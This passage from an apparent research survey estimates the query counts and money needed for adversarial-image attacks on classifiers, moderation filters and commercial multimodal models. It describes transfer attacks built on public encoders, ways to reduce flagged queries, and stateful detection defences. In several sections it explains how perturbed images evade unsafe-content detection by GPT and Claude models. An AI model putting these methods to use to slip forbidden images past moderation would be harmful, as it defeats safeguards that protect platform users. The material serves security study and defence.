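| RayS (2020) | Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023 | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | L∞ 8/255 | 328 | $0.33–0.49 |
| RayS (2020) | Liu and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | L∞ 0.05 | 263 | $0.26–0.39 |
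| ADBA | Liu and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | L∞ 0.05 | 102 | $0.10–0.15 |
| DPAttack (2026) | Liu and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | L∞ 0.05 | 39 | $0.04–0.06 |

Much of the drop from the Boundary Attack's original 100,000 queries to DPAttack's 39, a factor of more than 2,500, comes from a change in how success is measured. In the 2023 comparison, the same Boundary Attack needs 4,555 queries, about 22 times fewer than its original figure. The original figure was for finding small perturbations reliably, while the 2023 figure is the point at which half the images have a perturbation with an L2 distance of 10 or less. On a ResNet-50 input, a distance of 10 is a typical change of 6.6 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. An attack that must work on nearly every image, or with a smaller change, needs many more queries.

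When attacks are compared at the same perturbation size, the fall in queries is smaller but still large. At an L2 distance of 10, HopSkipJump needs 2.6 times fewer queries than the Boundary Attack. At an L∞ limit of 8/255, RayS needs 11 times fewer than HopSkipJump. The 2026 figures use a looser limit of 0.05 (12.75/255), so DPAttack's 39 queries are comparable to the 263 that RayS needed in the same test, not the 328 it needed at 8/255. In that test, DPAttack needed 6.7 times fewer queries than RayS. If that ratio also held at 8/255, DPAttack would need about 49 queries there, roughly 70 times fewer than HopSkipJump.

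The average number of queries fell less than the median. With a limit of 5,000 queries, RayS and DPAttack both succeeded on all 200 images, but RayS averaged 522 queries, 2.9 times DPAttack's 180. A few difficult images account for much of the total, and an attacker who can choose among photographs can skip them. Within 50 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 55% of images and RayS on 16.5%.

The 2026 paper's comparison with HopSkipJump is somewhat suspect. Liu and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on only 21% of images within 5,000 queries. In 2023, Debenedetti and colleagues reported success on half of images after 3,591 queries, on the same type of network and with a tighter budget, having adjusted one of the attack's settings on the advice of earlier research. The two papers' figures for RayS are much more consistent, so RayS is the safer baseline.

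DPAttack's advantage also shrinks against a defended model. With a limit of 1,000 queries against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of images and RayS on 44.5%. The median successful attack took 90 queries with DPAttack and 91 with RayS. Better starting patterns seem to help most against networks that are already easy to fool.

The untargeted figures are of little use for estimating how many queries an attacker needs to get one particular wrong answer. For label-only targeted attacks, the closest later evidence is a 2023 test by Feng and colleagues of QEBA, a relative of HopSkipJump that draws its random directions from a smaller set. Against an ImageNet model that also had a query-tracking defence, their adapted version succeeded on 96% of images with an average of 22,947 queries, or $23 to $34. That is less than a hundredth of the 2.7 million queries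 needed in 2018. However, the 2023 test limited a normalised L2 distance and the 2018 test limited L∞, so the true improvement could be considerably smaller.

### What the queries cost in money and time

The price of a query fell too, but by much less than the number of queries an attack needs. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues found that, after the first 2,500 queries, the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 for its detector of sexual content. At that rate, a million queries cost $2,400. In 2023, Feng and colleagues gave a range of $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries for Clarifai, Google and Microsoft. Even $1 is only 58% below the 2018 price.

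An out-of-date price would matter for a targeted attack but hardly at all for the cheapest untargeted ones. If services charged ten times the 2023 rate, DPAttack's median of 39 queries would still cost less than 60 cents, while QEBA's 22,947 queries would cost $229 to $344.

Waiting time once ruled out some attacks, just as fees did. If a service answers ten queries a second, 2.7 million queries take 75 hours for one image, while 39 queries take about four seconds. Sending queries in parallel saves time when an attack tests random directions, because the attacker can choose all 50 in advance, but it doesn't help with a binary search, where each query depends on the previous answer.

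The seller in the handbag example paid 50 cents for 500 queries per photograph. Cutting that to 180 queries would save 32 cents and raise the margin from $3.49 to $3.81. At 500 queries, the risk of losing the account cost the seller twice as much as the query fees.

### Tests on commercial services

Early demonstrations on real services were small. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, which labels the contents of photographs, and made it classify a picture of skiers as a dog. The service has thousands of classes, gives no full list of them, and returns scores for only a few at a time. The attackers started with a photograph of a dog and gradually changed it into the skiing picture while keeping the "dog" label. The final image differed from the original skiing picture by up to 0.1 per pixel value, twice the limit in their laboratory tests. They showed one example. *Making targeted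 black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that the attack took about 20,000 queries. At the 2023 prices, those queries would cost $20 to $30.

Debenedetti and colleagues note that the few earlier label-only attacks tested on commercial systems used only three to five images each, because larger tests cost too much. Success on so few images shows that an attack is possible, but gives almost no information about how often it will succeed.

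Rounding is another obstacle, and tests on a researcher's own model can miss it. Real services accept only ordinary 8-bit images, whose pixel values are limited to levels 1/255 apart, and many attacks rely on much smaller changes. Chen and colleagues used a step of 0.0001, about a fortieth of that gap, so after rounding the service would receive the same picture twice and return the same scores. The random noise in the 2018 attack on Inception-v3 had a typical size of 0.001, about a quarter of the gap. If the attacker starts from an ordinary 8-bit photograph, rounding would erase about 95% of those changes. An attacker therefore has to use larger steps, which make the estimates less precise.

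Debenedetti and colleagues measured how this affects RayS by attacking a commercial detector of sexual images with 200 photographs. The detector rates each picture from 1 to 5, and they counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a detection. They set the precision of the binary search to 1/255, so RayS could detect an improvement only when flipping a block of signs reduced the perturbation by at least that much. After 225 queries, the median perturbation was still 32/255, four times the budget in their ImageNet comparison. The changes were noticeable, though the pictures kept their sexual content.

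The researchers suspect that rounding made this target harder to attack, and another of their results supports this. Against an openly available detector of sexual images that accepted unrounded input, a variant of RayS reached a distortion of 8/255. Making 225 queries costs between 23 and 34 cents, so the quality of the result is a bigger obstacle than the price. Visible grain that looks harmless may be good enough for someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter.

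General labelling services have been much easier to fool. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports a 91% success rate on 100 photographs sent to Google Cloud Vision, with an L∞ budget of 12 on the 0 to 255 scale and an average of 2.9 queries per image, although the attack did most of its computation on 20 substitute models. DPAttack used no substitute models and changed Google's answer on every test image within a budget of 0.05, with a median of 21 queries, or about 3 cents. It also succeeded on all the images sent to Imagga, 90% of those sent to Baidu and 75% of those sent to Tencent, with median query counts between 21 and 23. ADBA succeeded on 53% of images on Google and 33% on Tencent.

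An untargeted success on these services may mean little because many of their labels overlap, as with the swapped breeds of sled dog. In the 2022 test, any change in the top label counted as a success. Google's response to the altered skiing picture listed "Dog" at 91% and "Dog Like Mammal" at 87%, so swapping those two would have counted. An attack on a detector with a single forbidden category can't succeed by swapping similar labels.

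## Attacks prepared on a substitute model

An attacker who prepares an adversarial example on a substitute model sends the target only the finished image. Once the attacker has a suitable substitute, the search requires only computation, but the attack fails if the example doesn't transfer to the target.

### Why an example transfers

Two models need only a little in common. The linear classifier from the earlier sections has 150,528 weights of size 0.01, and its photograph starts with a score of 3 for "cat". Suppose the attacker cannot see those weights but has a substitute whose weights have the same sign as the target's for a share a of the pixel values. Changes to those values lower the target's score and changes to the others raise it, so the score falls by

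150,528 × 0.01 × ε × (2a − 1)

With ε = 16/255, the score reaches zero when a is 51.6%. Two unrelated sets of random signs would agree on 50%, give or take about a tenth of a percentage point, so the resemblance can be slight but must be more than chance would produce. With ε = 2/255, the signs must agree on 63% of the values.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that the resemblance arises because models trained for the same task learn similar functions. Later measurements roughly fit this. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, made untargeted examples on ResNet-50 with ε = 16/255 and tried them on seven other ImageNet classifiers. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which builds its answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A standard gradient attack fooled the three other convolutional networks on 53%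 to 84% of images, but fooled the four transformers, which relate distant parts of the picture to each other, on only 14% to 22%.

Transfer also fails when the search exploits quirks of the substitute. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from models that match pictures with captions. The attacks it studies change each pixel value by at most 2/255 and replace one word of the caption, and they succeed if the correct match no longer ranks first. One older attack ends with a second round of changes to the caption. This extra computation pushed picture and caption further apart on the substitute, but it lowered the success rate on a different model from 35.7% to 32.4%. The researchers' own attack leaves the round out, makes two other changes, and reached 52.5% between the same two models. They report that it takes about 36% of the time of the strongest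 earlier attack.

The usual remedy is to make the search work under varied conditions. At each step, Liang and colleagues average the gradient over 20 copies of the image, distorted as if the camera had moved. This raised the success rate on the four transformers to between 54% and 82%. Ten steps with 20 copies each take 400 passes instead of 20, but at the prices assumed earlier, a dollar still pays for 9,000 images.

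### Training a substitute

In 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues showed that an attacker could build the substitute by querying the target. They started with a small set of handwritten digits, had the target label them, and trained a network on those labels. They used the network's gradients to create new images by altering the existing ones in the directions that changed its output fastest, had the target label the new images, and trained the network again.

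The targets were digit classifiers that online services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google had trained on MNIST. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples prepared on a substitute trained with 6,400 queries. With simpler substitutes trained with 800 queries, the rate was 96.19% for Amazon's classifier and 88.94% for Google's. At the 2023 prices for image services, 6,400 queries cost $6.40 to $9.60 and 800 cost about a dollar. The attacker pays this once, so spread over 1,000 altered images it comes to less than a cent per image.

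These results showed that hiding a model's parameters was weak protection, but they gave little evidence of whether the attacks would work on photographs. MNIST digits are tiny images that fall into only ten classes. The researchers had also supplied the training data themselves, so they knew exactly what task to imitate.

Other researchers used already trained networks as substitutes instead of training their own. Late in 2016 Yanpei Liu and colleagues found that untargeted examples made on one ImageNet network often fooled another, but targeted examples almost never made the second network output the chosen label. They got more targeted examples to transfer by using an ensemble, a group of substitutes that the perturbation must fool at the same time. A perturbation that works on all of them is less likely to depend on features specific to one. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, replacing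 one convolutional substitute with four raised the success rate of their best attack on a standard vision transformer from 64.5% to 80.1%.

### Free image encoders

Multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text and answer in words, changed what an attacker needs to imitate. Such a model usually contains an image encoder, a network that converts the picture into lists of numbers, called features, which the language model takes as input. If the features are wrong, the language model's description of the picture will be wrong too. An attacker can therefore prepare the attack on an image encoder alone, without imitating the much larger language model.

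Good encoders are free to download. OpenAI released the best known, CLIP, in 2021, having trained it to give a picture and its caption similar features. Other groups have since published larger versions. An attacker can pick a second picture showing what the model should "see" and look for a perturbation δ that moves the features of the original x toward those of the chosen picture x_c:

maximise the average over i of cos(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x_c)), subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

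Each fᵢ is one of the substitute encoders, and the cosine is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction. The attack is targeted, but less strict than forcing a particular label, because any description close enough to the chosen picture counts as a success.

Companies seldom publish the encoders inside their commercial models, so their resemblance to CLIP has to be inferred. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares CLIP encoders with two open multimodal models. The researchers fed both the same 1,000 captioned pictures and measured whether pictures with similar features in one also had similar features in the other. The late layers were similar, and some pairs of layers before the last were more alike than the final pair. The researchers' method, O-Attack, therefore uses several late layers, whereas earlier attacks had used only the final one.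 It also switches off random parts of the substitute models during the search. Without that randomness, its average success rate on six commercial models fell from 81.4% to 71.2%.

O-Attack's best result was 95.5%, on LLaVA v1.6, an open model whose image encoder is itself a version of CLIP. This fits the idea that shared encoders drive the transfer, though one model is weak evidence.

### Results on commercial multimodal models

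Two attacks from 2025 set the baseline. Zhaoyi Li and colleagues introduced M-Attack, which aligns random crops of the image with the chosen picture. Their paper's title claims success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. FOA-Attack added a patch-by-patch comparison of features. Neither attack queries the target while preparing the image.

Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack and six earlier attacks on 1,000 pairs of pictures. O-Attack used three CLIP encoders as substitutes, and ε was 16/255. The target model described the altered and chosen pictures, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, with a score above 0.5 counted as a success. On average, O-Attack succeeded on 77.1% of images across ten commercial models, while FOA-Attack averaged 44.0% and M-Attack 36.2%.

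Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, used the same ε on 100 pairs but counted any score of 0.3 or more. Their attack, VISTA, covers parts of the original picture one at a time and checks how a model's answers change, to find where a perturbation is likely to have the most effect. The VISTA-Victim variant queries the target for these answers, while VISTA-Proxy queries Qwen3-VL, a free model running on the attacker's own hardware, and never queries the target. Both variants get their gradients from eight public encoders.

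| Attack | Measured by | Queries to target | Score needed | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 0 | 0.3 | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 0 | 0.3 | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA-Proxy | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 0 | 0.3 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA-Victim | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 121 | 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
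| VISTA-Victim | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 121 | 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| M-Attack | Nie and colleagues | 0 | Above 0.5 | 29.1% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| FOA-Attack | Nie and colleagues | 0 | Above 0.5 | 35.0% | 48.3% | 50.2% |
| O-Attack | Nie and colleagues | 0 | Above 0.5 | 77.2% | 80.9% | 81.6% |

The models in the VISTA study were GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those in the O-Attack study were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6.

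The score required to count an attack as successful affects the success rate about as much as the choice of attack. VISTA-Victim's success rate on Claude is 70% at a threshold of 0.3, 31% at 0.5 and 11% at 0.7. The 0.3 threshold matches people's judgement of the gist. Three annotators checked 300 descriptions and accepted 77.7% of them as matching the chosen picture, while the automatic score accepted 79.3%. The attacks convey details less reliably. VISTA-Victim got GPT-5 to include all three keywords assigned to the chosen picture in its description for 22% of images, and the older FOA-Attack did so for 30%.

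The two studies also differ on which model is hardest to fool. M-Attack succeeded on 9% of images against Claude in one study and on 42.8% in the other, even though the second study used a stricter criterion for success. That gap is too large to be chance variation in a sample of 100 images. The studies used different picture pairs and model versions, and may also have prepared the images differently. Any claim that one company's model resists these attacks should therefore be based on more than one study.

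A model that describes altered pictures wrongly can also fail to flag unsafe ones. Nie and colleagues asked models to decide whether pictures from UnsafeBench, a collection used to test content moderation, were unsafe. GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before they were altered and 9.1% afterwards. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

### What 121 queries cost and what they buy

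VISTA-Victim uses 121 queries per image, one for a description of the untouched picture and three for questions about each of 40 partly covered versions. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy estimate the fees at $0.154 per image on GPT-5, $0.207 on Gemini 3.5 Flash and $0.213 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These equal $1.27, $1.71 and $1.76 per 1,000 queries.

GPT-5's price is within the $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries that image-recognition services charged in 2023, and the other two cost 14% and 17% more than $1.50. The price of a query has not fallen, although a query now returns sentences instead of a few labels. The attack costs less only because it needs fewer queries. The adapted QEBA attack of 2023 averaged 22,947 queries for a targeted, label-only success, about 190 times as many, which would cost $29 at GPT-5's price instead of 15 cents. The factor of 190 is only a rough guide because the two attacks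 differ in their targets, in how they limit the perturbation and in what counts as success.

Even VISTA-Victim's 121 queries may be unnecessary. VISTA-Proxy, which sends no queries, did only four to six percentage points worse, a difference within the margin of error for 100 images per model. When VISTA-Victim was limited to 61 queries, it did slightly worse than VISTA-Proxy on all three models. Most of the attack's strength comes from the public encoders. AttackVLM, a 2023 method that improves a transferred image by querying the target, used about 800 queries per image and succeeded on at most 3% of images.

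The variant without queries still requires the attacker to run Qwen3-VL. Preparing 100 images took 15.15 GPU-hours, or 30 cents per image at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. VISTA-Victim uses about 21 cents of GPU time per image for the perturbation, and fees bring the total to roughly 37 cents on GPT-5 and 42 cents on the other two models. M-Attack needs little more than a minute of GPU time per image, or about 4 cents, and did as well as either variant on GPT-5. The extra expense is worthwhile only on a model like Claude Sonnet 4.6, where M-Attack nearly always failed in the same study.

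### Where transfer fails

The clearest failure of attacks prepared on a substitute model involves guard models, separate models that screen requests for forbidden content before a multimodal model answers them. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to make four open guard models reject harmless pictures, so that a service would turn away its own users. The attack succeeded in 75.6% to 85.9% of cases when they had full access to the guard model, but in only 0.7% to 3.7% when they showed the same pictures to the other three. Pictures made for Llama Guard, for example, set off LLaVA-Guard in 0.9% of cases.

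Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the guard models' different image encoders. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by putting the same encoder into two guards. The drop could also come from their method, which optimizes the perturbation for 2,000 steps on a single model and trains it partly on that model's classification. Under those conditions, a search picks up features specific to the substitute. The researchers also didn't want the attack to transfer, because the attacker they imagine is a competitor who would prefer its own filter to keep working.

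Attacks designed to transfer have also failed badly when they used a single encoder. In the VISTA study, the version of AttackVLM that uses one CLIP encoder and no queries succeeded on 0% to 4% of images against the three commercial models. Another older attack used an ensemble of encoders and still succeeded on only 4% to 7%. The successful methods combined several encoders with random crops or other variation, so that the perturbation could not depend on one encoder or one exact view of the image.

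An attack's success also depends on its goal. To hide forbidden content, an attacker can make the model mistake it for almost any harmless scene. Making a harmless picture look forbidden requires a perturbation that suggests something specific enough to break a rule. This difference may explain part of the gap between the UnsafeBench results and those on guard models, but nobody has run both kinds of attack on the same models with the same substitutes.

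Attacks also succeed much less often when the changes must be smaller than 16/255, the limit that Kurakin and colleagues set for slight noise. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured VISTA-Victim at three such limits, and dividing the query fee by the success rate gives the fee per successful image.

| ε | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 97%, $0.16 | 85%, $0.24 | 70%, $0.30 |
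| 8/255 | 82%, $0.19 | 46%, $0.45 | 5%, $4.26 |
| 4/255 | 26%, $0.59 | 11%, $1.88 | 1%, $21.30 |

The $21.30 figure is based on one success in 100 attempts, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. O-Attack weakened less at 8/255, but its average on six commercial models still fell to 47.7%, from 81.4% on the same six at 16/255.

Newer versions of a model sometimes resist these attacks better. O-Attack succeeded on 77.2% of images against GPT-5.4 and on 64% against GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, the success rate against GPT-5.5 rose to 70%, so the extra reasoning didn't correct the model's misreading of the images. But VISTA-Proxy succeeded on 57% of images against Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on, and on 81% against the later Gemini 3.5 Flash. An attack made for older encoders may work less well after a company replaces the encoder,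 but a new version number isn't enough to conclude that the attack has weakened.

Processing an image before it reaches the model can help a defender somewhat. In a test with 50 images, averaging neighbouring pixels cut VISTA's success rate on GPT-5 from 94% to 56%, while JPEG compression made almost no difference. Normal processing on the companies' own websites did not stop the attack. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded 100 VISTA-Proxy images by hand and report that 92% succeeded. Because they had selected those images, the result shows that the perturbations can survive an ordinary upload, but not how often an unselected image would work.

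An attacker can't know in advance whether the substitute resembles the target closely enough for the attack to work. They can find out by sending the finished image to the target and reading its answer, which costs less than a fifth of a cent, though a content filter may flag the query.

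## What it costs to be noticed

A fee of a tenth of a cent is the full price of a query only if nothing happens when the target flags it. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore charge for flagged queries separately:

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the total number of queries, including flagged ones, and c₀ is the base cost of each, such as the fee. Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and c_flagged is the extra penalty for each. Whether a query counts as flagged depends only on the classifier's answer, so a harmless photograph that it wrongly flags counts, while a forbidden one that it misses does not.

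In their ImageNet comparison, the researchers treated each photograph's true class as the forbidden one. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the classifier flagged 244 of RayS's 328 queries and 1,789 of HopSkipJump's 3,591. Suppose the base cost is $0.001 and each flagged query costs an extra cent:

RayS: 328 × $0.001 + 244 × $0.01 = $2.77
HopSkipJump: 3,591 × $0.001 + 1,789 × $0.01 = $21.48

If the service closes a $20 account after ten flagged queries, each flagged query costs the attacker $2. RayS then costs $488 and HopSkipJump $3,582. Fees make up less than a thousandth of the RayS bill. RayS needs 11 times fewer queries than HopSkipJump but only 7.3 times fewer flagged ones, because the classifier flags three quarters of RayS's queries and half of HopSkipJump's.

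Penalties for flagged queries can also far exceed the fees for the newest attacks. If a filter flagged half of DPAttack's median of 39 queries, the attacker would pay 4 cents in fees and $39 in penalties.

### Trading flagged queries for harmless ones

RayS uses about 64% of its queries to measure how far the original image is from the decision boundary in a given direction. If the line between the original, which the filter flags, and a misclassified image, which it passes, is divided into 1,000 steps, a binary search finds the boundary in ten queries. On average, the filter flags five of them.

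Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that this is the egg-dropping puzzle, in which a person with only a few eggs has to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Each higher floor corresponds to an image one step closer to the original, and a broken egg corresponds to a flagged query. A person with one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time.

Counting the possible outcomes shows why there is no shortcut. Ten yes-or-no answers can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, which is enough to tell 1,000 positions apart. If the search must end at the first flagged query, then Q queries have only Q + 1 possible outcomes, because the flag comes at the first query, the second, and so on, or never. Telling 1,000 positions apart can then take 999 queries. With two flagged queries allowed, the number of outcomes is

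1 + Q + Q(Q − 1)/2

which passes 1,000 when Q is 45. One extra broken egg saves more than 950 queries.

The researchers also use a simpler two-stage search, which tests about every 32nd step until the filter flags one, then checks the last group step by step. It takes about 33 queries on average, two of them flagged. By the cost formula, binary search is cheapest when the penalty is below about 8 times the base cost, the two-stage search is cheapest from there to about 470 times, and the one-egg search is cheapest above that.

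None of this helps with queries that test a random direction near the boundary. The filter flags about half of those, and the attacker can't tell in advance which half. Queries of this kind make up 92% of HopSkipJump's total, so it has much less to gain than RayS.

### What the saving amounts to

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a modified RayS on three laboratory tasks: sorting images into the ordinary ImageNet classes, telling dogs from everything else, and detecting sexual images with an openly available detector. To reach a median perturbation of 8/255, the modified attack needed 103 to 181 flagged queries, while the original RayS needed 2.1 to 2.4 times as many. The modified attack also made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged queries as the original. The table applies the two assumed penalties to the ImageNet results. Its counts for the modified versions are calculated from the published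 ratios.

| Attack | Flagged | Unflagged | Cost at 1 cent per flag | Cost at $2 per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,789 | 1,802 | $21.48 | $3,582 |
| RayS | 244 | 84 | $2.77 | $488 |
| Modified RayS, one-egg search | 103 | 287 | $1.42 | $206 |
| Modified RayS, two-stage search | 138 | 77 | $1.60 | $276 |

The two-stage version beats the original RayS on both counts because of a second change, which ends a measurement as soon as the new direction is clearly better than the old one.

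The trade is much worse when the limit is on L2 distance. A modified HopSkipJump cut flagged queries on ImageNet by a factor of 1.56 but made about 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. It needed 1.1 million extra queries to avoid 342 flags, which is worthwhile only if a flag costs more than about 3,300 times the base cost. Debenedetti and colleagues consider these L2 attacks likely impractical.

On the commercial detector of sexual images, the original RayS attack needed 225 queries to reach a plainly visible perturbation of 32/255, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The modified version needed 311 queries for the same result, but the detector flagged only 79. At $1 per 1,000 queries, the modified version costs about 9 cents more and avoids more than half the flags.

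The detector's owner sells moderation to other companies and charges the same for every picture, so these flags carried no penalty. To estimate what a penalty would cost, the researchers used Meta's published rules, under which an account can't post for a day after seven violations. At seven flags per account, the modified attack would use up 12 accounts and the original 25. If accounts cost $20 each, one picture would cost $240 with the modified attack and $500 with the original. The seller in the handbag example, who earned $10 per success, would lose money either way. But because the restriction lasts only a day, a patient attacker could reuse accounts, and so would need fewer of them but more days.

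### How much worse is a flag?

The penalty for a flagged query is the least certain number in the calculation. Facebook lets users put 1,000 photographs in an album. X allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends accounts after "repeated violations", which Debenedetti and colleagues guess means five to ten. From these figures they estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one.

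Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that unflagged queries can use up more accounts than flagged ones. They consider an attack that makes a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts. If the attacker also opens a new account on reaching the daily limit of 2,400 posts, the unflagged queries use up about 400. Under these assumptions, a flagged query uses up only 240 times as much of an account as an unflagged one. The second assumption is harsh, since an account that has reached its limit works again the next day, but making all the unflagged queries from one account would take about 400 days, which is hardly better.

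Their own method takes the ratio of flagged to unflagged query costs as an input. It divides each search interval in proportion to the two costs and moves the random probes toward the unflagged side. On one ImageNet network, when a flagged query cost 100 times as much as an unflagged one and the total budget equaled the cost of 150,000 unflagged queries, the method reduced HopSkipJump's median L2 distance from 4.66 to 2.16. When a flagged query cost only twice as much, the distance fell from 2.24 to 2.13, so the method helps mainly when flagged queries cost far more than unflagged ones.

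Debenedetti and colleagues left open whether an attack designed from scratch to avoid flags could do much better than a modified existing one. Salmani and colleagues also modify existing attacks, so the question remains open. The 2023 paper recommends that researchers report both counts so readers can apply whatever penalty fits their system. It does not cover defences that look for patterns across queries.

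### Defences that remember earlier queries

A search for an adversarial example produces a long series of nearly identical pictures, which is suspicious even if the classifier passes every one. Query-tracking defences, usually called stateful defences, look for such series. As Feng and colleagues describe them, they reduce each incoming picture to a compact description, compare it with the descriptions of earlier pictures, and take action if the match is too close, such as rejecting the query or banning the account.

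Blacklight, a well-known defense from 2022, coarsely rounds each picture's pixel values so that small changes tend to disappear. It then converts segments of the picture into short codes and keeps 50 of them. If about half of the codes match those of an earlier picture, it rejects the query. It compares pictures across all accounts, so opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker. No standard attack succeeded in its developers' tests.

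Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can use rejections to learn how different the queries need to be, and adjust. For every combination of defence and dataset they tested, at least one adapted attack had a success rate of 99% or more. A targeted score-based attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 900 queries without a defence and about 1,500 with Blacklight. At 2023 query prices, the defence often added less than $1 to the cost of an attack. In the hardest case, a targeted label-only attack on ImageNet, it added about $18.

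These figures understate the cost because they cover only successful attempts. In that hardest case against Blacklight, HopSkipJump succeeded on 50% of images, with an average of 27,620 queries per success. If each failure used all 100,000 queries the test allowed, the attacker would pay for 127,620 queries per success, or $128 to $191.

The figures also leave out any penalty for a rejected query. On CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues tested one defence that bans accounts, and the six attacks each used between 2 and 21 accounts. The researchers regard accounts as cheap, but at $20 each the accounts would cost $40 to $420, while the query fees would stay below $2.

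A defender can make the comparison stricter, but it then catches more ordinary users. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold, it rejected 0.9% of harmless pictures instead of 0.2%, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. On a service that receives a million harmless pictures a day, that would mean 9,000 wrong rejections instead of 2,000. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues derived upper limits on the detection rate and showed how they depend on the false alarms a defender will accept (*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, 2023).

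Defenders have since developed better ways to link queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) connects each query to the most similar earlier one and looks for suspicious patterns in the resulting graph. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports detecting six adapted attacks within three queries on average and reducing their success rate to zero.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second test to reduce false alarms. Successive frames from a security camera look alike, but the model's scores for them should vary independently. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores follow a pattern over time. Lee and colleagues report that their system detected every attack sequence, with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for another leading defence. If one sequence in 1,000 were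 an attack, a 6% rate would still produce about 60 false alarms for every attack.

All three results come from the defences' own developers. Blacklight also had a perfect record until someone designed an attack against it, so the reported success rates of zero are best treated as provisional.

Query tracking also can't detect a search run on the attacker's own computer. Suppose an attack prepared on a substitute model works on only one picture in ten, and the attacker tries a new picture each time. The filter flags nine pictures per success on average, compared with 79 in the best result against the commercial detector. If flagged queries are penalised, the attacker therefore does better with transfer, even when it usually fails. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that training the substitute on the target's answers also requires submitting forbidden examples, so the advantage shrinks if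 the attacker has to do that.

### Costs outside the model

On a large platform, the classifier may be the last obstacle an attacker meets. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, describe four layers of defense that Facebook uses against spam and other abuse.

| Layer | What it checks | What it demands of an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a script or bot is acting | Slow queries, or work by hand |
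| Access | Whether the account or permission is legitimate | Accounts that don't look fake or stolen |
| Activity | Whether the account behaves like a normal user | Ordinary contacts, timing and volume |
| Application | Whether the content itself breaks a rule | An adversarial example |

Research on adversarial examples mostly deals with the bottom row. The automation layer is designed to stop anyone from sending many queries in a short time, as a label-only attack does. The 311 queries of the modified RayS would take more than two days at one post every ten minutes, compared with half a minute at ten queries a second.

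The layers also make the platform's responses less informative. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same input may get different responses. The platform may remove the post, show a CAPTCHA, ban the user or wait. This makes binary search unreliable. If one response in ten comes from something other than the classifier, a ten-query search has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting ten informative answers.

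In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that research on evasion attacks routinely assumes attackers don't face such costs. One example is a 2023 attack by Xiaojun Xu and colleagues on a system for detecting improper access to hospital records. Even an attacker with partial knowledge was assumed to know about 24,700 of the access requests made in a week. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe 140 in that time. They also ask how hospital staff would get hold of the detection model and hide their experiments with it.

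They make a similar objection to the work on flagged queries. They say that reducing the number to a few hundred is progress, but that this is still plenty to alert a defender. This is clearly right for a single account, since Meta's rules restrict it after seven. The 79 flagged queries look less alarming when spread over 12 accounts, at six or seven each, unless the platform compares pictures across accounts as Blacklight does.

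Their own experiment shows how easily a detector can catch a simple search. Square Attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier in all 100 trials, after an average of 63 queries. With a version of Blacklight that compared each query with the last 50, the attack succeeded in only 24 trials. The detector caught it in the other 76, after an average of 17 queries. On an adversarially trained classifier, the attack succeeded in 13 trials.

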